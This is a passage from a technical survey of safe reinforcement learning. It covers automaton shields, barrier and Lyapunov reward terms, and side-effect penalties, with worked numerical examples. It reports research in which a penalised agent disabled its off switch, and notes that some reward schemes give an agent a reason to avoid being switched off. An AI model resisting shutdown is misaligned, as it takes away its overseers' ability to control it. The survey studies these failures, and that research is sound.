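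These results are compatible with the finite threshold p* from the previous section, above which a failure penalty always produces the best safe policy, because they concern a designer who knows less about the problem. Massiani and colleagues fix a deterministic problem and prove that it has a threshold. The impossibility results are about a single reward that must work for all transition probabilities and is chosen before anyone knows them. In the slippery ledge example, each slip probability had its own threshold, and no penalty exceeded them all.

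The same pattern holds for more general specifications. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) proves that in a given environment, the policy that maximizes the reward is also the most likely to satisfy the formula if the rewards are small enough and the discount factor is large enough. How large the discount factor must be again depends on probabilities that the learner doesn't know. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes such methods as using proxies that match the true objective only in a limit that no actual setting reaches.

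A designer can also change the specification. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) studies a version of linear temporal logic in which later events matter less. When all its discount factors are equal, a discounted reward can express the specification exactly. An agent can then learn to satisfy it without knowing the environment's transition probabilities in advance, but "always" now gives less weight to later violations. For a delivery robot that gets a full inspection every night, a guarantee for one day's steps may be all the designer wanted.

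### Safety rules that depend on history

Some safety rules apply to a sequence of states, such as "Never spend more than three steps in a row on the ledge." The robot's current position doesn't show whether its next step would break this rule, so no function of that position can certify that the robot will follow it.

The usual remedy is to run a small automaton alongside the robot. Here the automaton is a counter that goes up with each step on the ledge and returns to zero when the robot leaves. If the count reaches four, the counter enters a "violated" state and stays there. The pair (position, counter) is then an ordinary state, and "the counter is not in its violated state" is an ordinary invariant. This works for every regular safety property, meaning a rule whose violations a finite automaton can recognise as soon as they happen. However, it can multiply the number of states by up to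 the size of the automaton.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines this construction with eventual discounting, under which a violation has the same cost whenever it happens. Its agent has a task policy that maximises the ordinary reward and a backup policy that minimises a cost of 1 for entering the violated state. The backup policy's cost is discounted this way, so its expected value is the probability of ever breaking the rule. On the platform, staying would have an expected cost of 1 and crossing 0.2, so the backup policy would cross for any slip probability above zero.

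For each action the task policy proposes, a shield then considers the risk of taking that action and following the backup policy afterwards. If this risk is above the limit for that step, the backup policy acts instead. If the limits for all steps add up to at most ε and the backup policy is safe enough at the start, the probability that the run ever breaks the rule is at most ε. For an endless run, the limits have to shrink quickly. With one series that Goodall and Belardinelli suggest and ε = 0.05, the limit at the hundredth step is about three in a million.

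The task policy also learns from the shield's decisions. A rejected action gets a value of 0, which is no better than any permitted action because the method requires task rewards to be non-negative. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that in finite problems the task values converge to the best possible under the shield's restrictions. The resulting policy is the best among those that keep to the step limits, but dividing the same total risk less evenly across steps might earn more reward.

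The impossibility results still apply, so the method assumes that looking a known number of steps H ahead is enough to reveal any action whose risk exceeds the limit. Suppose an action leads to a platform with no exit, where the robot slips with probability 0.000001 per step. The robot is certain to fail there eventually, but the shield has to look more than 51,000 steps ahead to detect a risk of even 5%. If H were set to 100, the shield would allow the action. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest raising H until the agent reaches the desired safety level, but tests of ordinary length would not reveal this failure either.

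In their experiments on small problems, the agent usually met its safety target and earned more reward than the alternatives. When they gave the shield the true transition probabilities, the agent earned more than ProbShield, a method with comparable guarantees, in all four environments tested. For example, in a grid world with a safety target of 0.99, the agent scored 26.3 with a measured safety of 0.997, while ProbShield scored 19.0 with a measured safety of 0.985. In a media-streaming problem, the agent's measured safety was 0.951, below the target of 0.96 but within experimental error.

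They also trained a neural-network version on the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which takes an automaton of 31 states. The agent had a low violation rate and higher returns than the other methods. A second rule included never running out of oxygen and never being hit. An agent with no safety training also had few violations of this rule, because playing well mostly consists of following it.

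## Barrier functions as reward terms

A failure penalty gives an agent one step from failure the same safety reward as an agent a hundred steps away, and agents learn where the safe region ends only by leaving it. A barrier function has different values in those two states, so many designers add it to the reward, hoping that the agent will learn to slow down before it fails.

They do this in several ways. In the table, h is a barrier function with rate α, L is a Lyapunov function that should shrink by a fraction λ at each step, and w is a weight the designer chooses.

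| Term | Added to the reward for a step from s to s' |
| --- | --- |
| Raw residual | w[h(s') − (1 − α)h(s)] |
| Clipped residual | w min{0, h(s') − (1 − α)h(s)} |
| Log barrier | w log h(s'), or minus infinity if h(s') ≤ 0 |
| Lyapunov decrease term | −w max{0, L(s') − (1 − λ)L(s)} |

The barrier residual is non-negative exactly when a step meets the barrier condition. The raw residual rewards the agent for doing better than the condition requires and penalizes it for breaking the condition, while the clipped residual only penalizes. A log barrier depends only on the state the agent reaches, and it falls without limit as h approaches zero.

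### What the raw residual pays for

In *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) add the raw residual to an ordinary task reward. They use the continuous-time residual, the rate of change of h plus a multiple of h, and estimate the rate of change from successive states, so they need no model of the system. They argue that an agent maximising the new total will also satisfy the barrier condition, but they note that the method gives no safety guarantee.

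The raw residual looks a lot like potential-based shaping, since both compare a function of the next state with the same function of the present one. Adding and subtracting h(s)/γ shows how they differ:

h(s') − (1 − α)h(s) = (1/γ)[γh(s') − h(s)] + (1/γ − 1 + α)h(s).

The first part is potential-based shaping with the potential h/γ. By the shaping theorem, it doesn't change the optimal policies, except through its effects at terminal states. The second part is a reward at every step proportional to h. Its coefficient can't be zero, because 1/γ − 1 and α are both positive. In most designs h measures distance from the boundary, so the raw residual rewards the agent for staying far from it, whether or not the boundary is dangerous to a skilled agent.

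On the ledge, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the second part pays 0.61 per step for each unit of h. At weight 1 this is enough to reverse the order of the three safe places:

| State | h | Task reward per step | Payment for distance | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall | 2 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.42 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| Ledge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A robot that starts on the ledge now walks back to the wall and stays there. This behavior has a return of 13.52 under the new reward, compared with 11 for jumping and 10 for staying on the ledge. Its task return is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.07, although it could safely have earned 10.

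No weight w makes a robot on the ledge stay there. Below about 0.78 it jumps, and above that it retreats to the wall. Jumping incurs a penalty of w, because h is −1 at failure and the episode ends there, so staying is better than jumping only when w is above 2. At that weight, the reward per step is already 2.64 at the wall, compared with 1 on the ledge. The jump at low weights is also a counterexample to the argument that maximising the total reward enforces the barrier condition.

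A smaller α reduces the reward for distance. At α = 0.05, this reward is 0.16 per unit of h, and weights between 2 and 2.45 produce the best safe policy from every starting place. Once α exceeds about 0.086, no weight produces the best safe policy from every starting place.

The reward for staying far from the boundary matters less when the task also favours those states. Nilaksh and colleagues first tested their method on CartPole, where the pole should stay upright and the limits are on its angle, so the safest state is also the goal. They tried a quadratic h, which peaks in the middle of the permitted range, and an exponential h, which is nearly flat inside the range and drops steeply near the limits. To stabilise the pole, the agent with the quadratic barrier used 59% as much energy as an agent with the ordinary reward, and the agent with the exponential barrier used 79% as much.

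They then trained three simulated walkers to run, with h measuring each joint's distance from the ends of its range. In the table, the agent with the ordinary reward scores 1 on both measures, and lower is better.

| Walker | Energy for its speed, quadratic | Energy for its speed, exponential | Training time, quadratic | Training time, exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
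| Half-Cheetah | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

"Energy for its speed" is the energy spent in an episode divided by the square of the mean speed, averaged over the 100 best runs. "Training time" is how long the agent took to reach the ordinary agent's top speed. The gains in energy efficiency and learning speed are useful, but neither measure counts how often a joint went past its limits, so the results give little evidence of whether the term kept the walkers inside the safe region. Some of the energy saving probably comes from the reward for distance from the joint limits, which discourages large joint movements.

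Nilaksh and colleagues also trained a barrier policy for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. In simulation, it used 78% as much energy as the ordinary policy. In the hardware run they show, the ordinary policy fell over and the barrier policy didn't, even though the ordinary policy had trained for twice as long. These results are encouraging for walking robots, but they don't cover tasks like the ledge, where the safe position with the highest reward is right at the boundary.

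### The window for the clipped residual

Clipping the residual at zero removes the reward for distance. Any step that meets the barrier condition leaves the reward unchanged, and a step that violates it reduces the reward by w times the shortfall.

With α = 0.5, two steps in the ledge example violate the condition. Jumping takes h from 0 to −1, a shortfall of 1. Walking from the middle to the ledge takes h from 1 to 0, where the condition requires at least 0.5, a shortfall of 0.5. The designer wants to prevent the jump, but the walk to the ledge is part of the best safe policy.

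The weight w must therefore be between 2 and 9. Jumping is worth 12 − w and staying on the ledge is worth 10, so staying is better only if w is above 2. Walking from the middle to the ledge and staying there is worth 0.5 − 0.5w + 9, and standing in the middle forever is worth 5, so walking to the ledge is better only if w is below 9.

| Weight | Raw residual | Clipped residual |
| --- | --- | --- |
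| 0.5 | Walks to the ledge and jumps | Walks to the ledge and jumps |
| 1 | Goes to the wall | Walks to the ledge and jumps |
| 3 | Goes to the wall | Walks to the ledge and stays |
| 10 | Goes to the wall | Stops in the middle |

(The last entry is for a robot that starts at the wall or in the middle. One that starts on the ledge stays there.)

The weight on a failure penalty has the same lower limit of 2 but no upper limit, because a safe policy never incurs the penalty. The weight on the clipped residual has an upper limit because the barrier condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Some safe steps violate the condition, and if one of them leads somewhere valuable, a large enough weight will stop the agent from taking it. At weight 10, a robot starting from the wall gets a task return of 4.7 instead of 8.75.

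The rate α determines how many safe steps break the condition, and so how wide the window is:

| α | Weights that work, raw residual | Weights that work, clipped residual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2 to 2.45 | 2 to 3.85 |
| 0.25 | None | 2 to 5.74 |
| 0.5 | None | 2 to 9 |
| 0.9 | None | 2 to 45 |
| 1 | None | Anything above 2 |

A larger α increases the raw residual's reward for distance from the edge, but lets the agent take larger steps towards the edge without a penalty from the clipped residual. At α = 1 the clipped residual penalizes only steps that end outside the region, so on the ledge it is an ordinary failure penalty. To give the agent some warning before it fails, a designer has to choose a smaller α and accept an upper limit on the weight.

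This agrees with reports from people who use these terms. Kushwaha and Biron conclude that barrier shaping is easy to add to standard algorithms and can make exploration more efficient, but gives only soft safety and a "brittle safety–optimality trade-off". They write that a badly tuned weight may fail to prevent violations or may make the policy too conservative, which are the two ends of the window. They also describe work by Marvi and Kiumarsi, who proved that a barrier term in a control cost preserves both safety and optimality when its coefficient has a suitable value. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) also say that reward shaping alone is sensitive to the choice of weights.

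Designers sometimes need a reward term that is too conservative. On the wet ledge, no failure penalty was large enough to keep the robot in the middle for every slip probability. The clipped residual with α = 0.5 penalizes the robot for walking onto the ledge at all, before it can slip. A weight above 6.4 is enough when the slip probability is 0.01, and a weight above 9 is enough for any slip probability, however small. However, the robot also stays off a dry ledge.

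### Conditions for leaving the best safe policy alone

The window exists because the best safe policy has to break the barrier condition once, on its way to the ledge. If it never had to, the upper limit would disappear. More generally, suppose that actions have definite results and that the safety term is never positive, as with the clipped residual. The best safe policy is then optimal for the total reward if

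1. the term is zero on every step that this policy takes;
2. the term on any step that leaves the safe region is larger in size than anything the agent could gain by leaving.

Adding the term never raises a policy's return, and by the first condition it leaves the return of the best safe policy unchanged, so no other safe policy can have a higher return. An unsafe policy must leave the region at some step, and by the second condition it would have earned a higher return by acting safely from that point on.

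The first condition is sufficient but not necessary. With α = 0.5 and a weight of 3, the ledge robot receives a penalty of 1.5 for walking onto the ledge, and the walk is still worthwhile. But a designer who relies on this has to know how valuable the ledge is.

Choosing a different h can meet the first condition. If we add 1 to h in the three safe places, the whole walk to the ledge meets the barrier condition at α = 0.5, and the jump has a shortfall of 1.5. Any weight above 1.33, however large, then produces the best safe policy.

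A function h that is constant on the whole safe region also works, whatever the rate. The optimal value function for Tan and colleagues' survival reward is one example. Even the raw residual is then harmless on the ledge, because its reward for distance is the same everywhere in the safe region and so acts as a survival bonus, with the usual risk of stalling. But a constant h gives no warning near the edge, which was the reason for using a barrier function. A sloping h gives the agent earlier feedback but risks steering it away from its best safe policy.

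The second condition depends on how negative h is just outside the region, but the definition of a barrier function requires only that h be negative on the failure set. If h at failure were −0.01 instead of −1, the weight would have to be above 200 to stop the jump, but any weight above 9 would still keep the robot in the middle, so no weight would work. If h at failure were −100, any weight between 0.02 and 9 would work.

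In a problem with continuous states, an agent can often leave the region by an arbitrarily small amount, so the shortfall can be close to zero. A designer can add a fixed penalty for any exit, however slight. When the region is the whole kernel, the agent incurs this penalty as soon as failure becomes unavoidable, so unlike the threshold p*, the penalty need not grow with the time the system takes to fail. When h certifies only part of the kernel, the best safe policy may need to leave that part, in which case the first condition fails again.

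### Terms that grow without limit

A log barrier seems to remove the need for a lower limit on the weight w, because any positive weight times minus infinity is minus infinity. A barrier built from h would forbid the robot from standing on the ledge, where h is 0, so we use h + 1, which is 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the four states. This barrier adds 1.10w for a step that ends at the wall, 0.69w for one that ends in the middle, nothing for one that ends on the ledge, and minus infinity for the jump. The robot never jumps, and it follows the best safe policy for any weight up to about 0.65. Above that, it prefers the wall.

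A log barrier should have a small weight, whereas a failure penalty should have a large one. Log barriers come from optimisation, where interior-point methods shrink the weight towards zero as they approach the solution. This is difficult for a learning agent because a term with a tiny weight is negligible almost everywhere and then plunges at the boundary, and a neural network has to fit that plunge from a few samples near it.

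Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints*, describe a related problem with the time step. A simulator evaluates the cost only at separate moments, so the cost can change abruptly between one moment and the next when the system is near a constraint. The networks that estimate values and choose actions are then prone to diverge. They describe the weight as a trade-off between optimality and safety during learning, and change the standard log barrier in two ways:

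- They recentre it, by subtracting its value and slope at a chosen point. The cost is then zero at that point and positive elsewhere. If the point is the system's target, the barrier no longer pushes the system away from the target.
- They relax it, by replacing the part closest to the boundary with a function that stays finite.

Relaxing the barrier makes it easier to learn from, but the weight then has a lower limit again. If the ledge robot gets −10 instead of minus infinity, the weight has to be above 0.2 to prevent the jump, and the usable range is 0.2 to about 0.65. In addition to the cost, Zhang and colleagues build the slope of the barrier into the policy, so that the controller pushes back as the system nears a constraint, and they evaluate each policy several steps ahead.

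In an earlier study, *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) used a barrier term to train a controller for an electricity network. The controller acts after a short circuit, when voltages drop and have to recover on a fixed schedule. Each voltage must return to 80% of its normal level within 0.33 seconds, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. The controller can cut off up to 20% of the demand at each of three points in the network at every step. The barrier term subtracts a multiple of 1/(v − b)² from the reward for each monitored voltage v, where b is the limit in force at that moment.

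Vu and colleagues trained on nine scenarios in a simulated network with 39 connection points and 10 generators. In a test with a short circuit at one of the training locations, a controller trained without the barrier term missed the 90% deadline at three of the four monitored points and the 95% deadline at two. With the barrier term, all four recovered on time. The barrier controller also did better after a short circuit at a location outside the training set. Vu and colleagues plot the voltages but do not report how much demand each controller cut off, so it is unclear whether the barrier controller did better by cutting off more.

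Vu and colleagues also argue that the voltages almost surely never cross a limit, because training increases the expected reward and so the reward can't tend to minus infinity. This would be right if a voltage had to pass through the limit exactly, but a sampled voltage can be above the limit at one step and below it at the next, and the term 1/(v − b)² is finite at both steps.

The term is also symmetric about the limit, which creates a problem when the voltage is already too low. With a limit of 0.9, the term is 100 at a voltage of 0.80, rises to 2,500 at 0.88, is also 2,500 at 0.92 and falls back to 100 only at 1.00. Taken alone, it discourages the controller from raising a low voltage, though the reward's separate penalties for low voltage work against this. A true log barrier, which stays at minus infinity below the limit, would avoid the symmetry but would give the controller no reason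 to prefer a small violation to a large one.

A log barrier also needs a valid barrier function inside it, such as a car's distance to a wall minus its stopping distance. The logarithm of the distance alone can be large even when the car can no longer stop before the wall.

### Lyapunov terms

For a Lyapunov function L, which falls as the system approaches its target, the condition L(s') ≤ (1 − λ)L(s) is the barrier condition with h = −L and α = λ, so the same identity applies:

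(1 − λ)L(s) − L(s') = (1/γ)[L(s) − γL(s')] − (1/γ − 1 + λ)L(s).

The first part is again potential-based shaping, with the potential −L/γ. The second part penalizes the agent at every step for its distance from the target. In the ledge example, the corresponding reward for distance from the boundary ruined the robot's task. Here the designer wants the system to go to the target, so the penalty describes the task.

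Some designers use only the potential-based part. Kushwaha and Biron give its formula as a multiple of γΦ(s') − Φ(s) with Φ = −L. They list "can distort optimality" as a drawback of Lyapunov shaping in general, but this form can't do that if the potential is zero at terminal states. For the same reason, it can't stabilise a system whose optimal policy is unstable. In a cart-pole example, they write the term with the opposite sign, which would reward the agent for moving away from the target. Such a mistake could slow learning badly but wouldn't change the optimal policy.

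Reward terms that do change the optimal policy have become popular for humanoid robots. In *CLF-RL*, Li, Olkin and colleagues (2025) compute a reference walking motion, then define L as a weighted square of the differences between the robot's positions and speeds and those of the reference. One reward term is largest when L is zero, and another penalises the robot when L does not shrink fast enough. Unlike an ordinary tracking reward, the second term distinguishes a robot returning to the reference from one drifting away with the same error.

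Li and colleagues tried two versions of the decrease term. One passes the residual through a smooth function that keeps its sign, so the robot is rewarded for converging faster than required. The other clips the residual, so the robot is only penalized for converging too slowly. They found that the smooth version could dominate the rest of the reward, depending on the weights. The clipped version was less sensitive to its weight but needed careful scaling. In the final reward, the tracking term had a weight of 10 and the decrease term a weight of 2.

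In simulation, a policy trained with both terms held its commanded speed more accurately than one trained with the tracking term alone, although both walked reasonably well. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the policy kept its speed with an extra 3.55 kilograms in a backpack, while a policy with a conventional hand-tuned reward drifted off course and hit a table. The second comparison is less informative about Lyapunov functions because the conventional policy had no reference motion to follow. *Chasing Stability* (Olkin, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to running, with both feet off the ground for part of each stride.

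A proof of stability came later. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that minimises the discounted sum of

βL(s) + ρ max{0, L(s') − (1 − λ)L(s)}

and assume that some controller, not necessarily the learned one, can always shrink L by a fraction λ. Let J(s) be the lowest total cost from state s. The argument for discrete time has three steps.

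- The assumed controller never pays the second term, and L shrinks geometrically under it, so its total cost is at most βL(s)/(1 − γ(1 − λ)). The optimal cost J(s) can't be higher than this.
- Every step of the optimal policy costs at least βL(s). By the first step, that is at least (1 − γ(1 − λ))J(s).
- J(s) equals the cost of the present step plus γJ(s'). Subtracting the least that the present step can cost leaves J(s') ≤ (1 − λ)J(s).

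With λ = 0.1, the optimal cost falls by at least a tenth at every step, and after 22 steps it is below a tenth of its starting value. J is therefore a Lyapunov function for the optimal policy. L need not shrink at every step, so the agent can briefly move away from the target if this brings it back sooner. Since J never rises, the states where J is below a given level also form an invariant region, as long as they lie in the area where the assumptions hold.

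The result does not depend on the weight ρ of the decrease term. The proof would work with ρ = 0, because the penalty βL(s) for distance from the target is enough for stability. At least for the optimal policy, ρ does not need to be tuned to fall within a particular range. The benefit that Li and colleagues measured from the decrease term must have another source, perhaps faster learning or a better choice among stable policies. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* reports a similar finding for a learning algorithm.

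The algorithm is REINFORCE, a basic method that adjusts a policy to lower its total cost. The 2026 paper shows that when the cost is itself the Lyapunov function, REINFORCE's updates match those of a Lyapunov-based method up to a scale factor.

Real rewards contain other terms, such as a charge for motor effort. Olkin, Compton and Ames prove that stability survives these if, under the assumed controller, their cost is at most some multiple c of L(s). Close to the target, their condition reduces to

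c < kγλ/(1 − γ),

where k is the charge per unit of L. With λ = 0.1, the other terms can cost up to 9.9 times as much as the charge for distance when γ = 0.99, but only 0.9 times as much when γ = 0.9. The condition also requires the other costs to vanish at the target. A charge for effort can satisfy this if the robot can rest there. A task reward that pays more somewhere else, as the ledge does for a robot whose target is the wall, cannot.

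The theorem covers exactly optimal policies near a fixed target. Olkin and colleagues extend it to learned policies whose actions stay within a fixed distance of the optimal ones. Such policies bring the system close to the target but not necessarily onto it. In simulation, a policy trained with PPO to bring a simple mass to rest kept it within the predicted bound from all 2,000 sampled starting states. A simulated humanoid trained with the same kind of reward also settled into a steady walk from standing. The proof does not yet cover walking, where the target is a repeating motion and each footfall changes the robot's speed abruptly.

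## Penalties for side effects and lost options

A designer has to know the failure set in advance to write a barrier function, but nobody can list everything that must not happen around a robot that works among people and furniture. A robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way because breaking vases doesn't lower its reward. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed penalising an agent for losing options, meaning states it could have reached or goals it could have achieved. The designer can then preserve those options without having to define failure.

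### Two measures of lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into a baseline state b and a measure of how far the present state s falls short of it. Their measure starts from R(s; x), which describes how easily the agent can get from s to another state x. It is the expected value of γ_rᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the best route and γ_r is a discount factor used only for this purpose. R is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all n states:

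d(s; b) = (1/n) × the sum, over states x, of max{0, R(b; x) − R(s; x)}.

The designer subtracts w times this from the task reward, for some weight w.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the best return it could get under that reward after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares a with the no-op ∅, the action of doing nothing:

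penalty(s, a) = [the sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅)].

Relative reachability doesn't penalize gains in options, while this penalty discourages both gains and losses. The rationale is that very different goals often depend on the same things. Broken factory equipment, for example, gets in the way of most goals, including the one the designer meant to specify. An agent that stays able to pursue random goals may therefore also stay able to pursue the intended one.

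Suppose a box stands on the middle of three squares along a wall. The robot can push it left and later back, or push it right into a corner, where it stays forever. If we ignore the robot's own position and set both discount factors to 0.9, the reachabilities of the left, middle and corner squares from the middle are 0.9, 1 and 0.9. After a push to the left they are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, an average loss of 0.063. After a push into the corner they are 0, 0 and 1, an average loss of 0.633.

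For attainable utility, take three auxiliary rewards, each giving 1 for every step that starts with the box on one particular square.

| Action | Q for left, middle, corner | Total change | Attainable utility penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 8.1, 10, 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push left | 9, 9.1, 7.29 | 2.61 | 0.10 | 0.063 |
| Push into the corner | 0, 1, 9 | 18 | 0.69 | 0.633 |

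If the corner push opens a short route worth 1 and the left push opens a longer route worth 0.8, the robot pushes left for any w between 0.35 and 12.6 with relative reachability, and between 0.34 and 8.0 with attainable utility. At lower values it chooses the corner push, and at higher values it does nothing.

Neither measure lets gains cancel losses. If they did, the penalty in this static world would be the change in a single function of the state. Without discounting, such a penalty is potential-based shaping, which can't change the best policy.

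### A price on options

In the ledge example, relative reachability can stop the robot from jumping even though nothing specifies that falling is a failure. With γ_r = 1, the term penalizes only complete loss of access to a state. Walking incurs no penalty, and jumping incurs a penalty of 0.75w because it cuts the robot off from three of the four states. Any w above 2.67 then produces the best safe policy, and the term meets the previous section's conditions for leaving that policy unchanged. With γ_r = 0.9, walking towards the ledge also incurs a small penalty, and w has to be between 2.95 and about 95 to produce the best safe policy.

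The penalty works here because the robot can't leave the failure state. If it could climb back up, the undiscounted penalty for jumping would be zero, however much damage the fall did. The penalty would still apply to a harmless step that the robot can't reverse.

A barrier condition forbids a step regardless of what the agent would gain from it, while these penalties only reduce the reward for taking it. Relative reachability is never more than 1, so a task reward above w always outweighs the penalty. The penalties also set no minimum on the options an agent must keep, so it can give them up a few at a time as long as each loss earns enough reward. A low penalty now therefore doesn't rule out harmful steps later, whereas meeting a barrier condition at every step guarantees safety for all time.

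### Choosing what to compare with

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Typical distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The state when the agent began | Prevents changes that others make |
| Inaction | The present state if the agent had done nothing since it began | Undoes the task's own effects |
| Stepwise inaction | The present state if the agent had done nothing at the last step | Leaves delayed damage in place |

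Krakovna and colleagues tested the first distortion, called interference, in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, the relative reachability penalty made the agent knock the dish off, because some states would become unreachable once the customer ate it.

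The inaction baseline solves this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it causes offsetting. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so an agent that saves it keeps incurring a penalty for the difference. With discounted relative reachability, the agent collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt.

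The stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, penalizes each action only once, and agents using it passed both tests. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it for the same reason. The 2018 tests were favourable to every penalty, because the researchers chose each weight using a performance score that the agent couldn't observe.

The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing would no longer save it. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates doing nothing for a while after the action and after the no-op, then compares the two futures.

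Rollouts were also necessary in Turner and colleagues' test of whether an agent would disable its off switch. Penalising only losses permits this, because an agent that stays on has more options than one that a person switches off, so they penalise gains too. But comparing single steps isn't enough. With γ = 0.996 and an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch now scores only 1 more than waiting, because the agent could still disable it at the next step. Being switched off would lower the score by 250. The version with rollouts passed this test and four others, while the version without them disabled the switch.

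Even rollouts do not give an agent a reason to undo the harm it sets in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) discusses the resulting conflict between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting.

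The 2020 paper returns to the inaction baseline and rewards the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks. For each future goal i, the reward is proportional to

min{Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(b)},

where V is γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach the goal. The agent can't get more than Vᵢ(b), and it gets exactly that by doing nothing. It therefore has no reason to interfere when there is no task reward, at least if actions have definite results. In small grid worlds the exact method caused no side effects and no interference. A neural-network approximation in the largest world caused 1.04 side effects per episode, against 3 for an agent with no penalty.

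Offsetting is still possible with this baseline. The proposed remedy is to reward the agent at every step for the finished result, such as an intact vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that an agent rewarded this way has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of the task, which the agent should leave alone, from damage it caused along the way, which it should repair. This works only for tasks with a distinct goal state.

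All the versions based on inaction also assume that doing nothing is a reasonable default. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would ruin the upholstery anyway, so an agent with a stepwise baseline gets no penalty for spilling coffee on it. On the wet ledge, staying put is the no-op, so the robot isn't penalized for it even though it will eventually slip. With a rollout, the robot would get the penalty when it steps onto the ledge.

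### Doing too little

In Turner and colleagues' 2019 tests, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Ending the episode reduces every auxiliary value to zero, which makes the scaled penalty exactly 1. If the penalty has weight w, finishing is worth 1 − w, so an agent with w above 1 never finishes.

They suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues point out that the agent can then go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In the box example with relative reachability, if the longer route is worth only 0.15, the usable weights run from 1.49 to 2.37. A designer who starts at 10 and keeps halving tries 2.5, where the robot does nothing, and then 1.25, where it pushes the box into the corner. If the longer route is worth 0.1 or less, no weight makes the robot choose it.

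A better penalty weight can't help when the measure ignores what matters. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the total mass of its waste, so it may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Auxiliary rewards can reflect such differences, but then the designer has to specify values again, which the method was meant to avoid. In chaotic environments, almost any action changes the future a great deal, so the penalty discourages ordinary movement as much as real damage.

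### The SafeLife experiments

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells, and can disturb fragile patterns just by walking near them. The paper concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before they could handle such large, changing worlds.

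Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with one auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning Q-values for this reward. It then trained on the task, usually for 3.9 million steps, while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

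The tasks were to build grey patterns or remove red ones. Side effects were changes to green patterns, which did not affect the task reward. The side-effect score measured how much the final green cells differed from those that would have existed without the agent. For each task, the researchers generated four sets of eight levels and trained agents on each set, usually with five random seeds. The table compares the penalised agent with one trained by PPO on the task reward alone.

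| Task | Reward relative to PPO | Side effects relative to PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state reduced side effects more in the second and third tasks, but agents with this penalty earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, these agents usually earned nothing, because the starting-state baseline also penalized them for changes they didn't cause.

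Turner and colleagues were surprised that one uninformative auxiliary reward was enough, and that four or eight worked worse. They suspect that destroying patterns lowers the value of most goals at once. They also suggest that the penalty may act as a shaping reward, because the penalised agents sometimes learned faster. Neither explanation has been proved. In separate runs on the first task, the default settings left just over half of PPO's side effects, so the 28% may be a lucky result. Raising the final weight to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

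The results are good evidence that the method can work outside tiny grids. But the researchers tested the main agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

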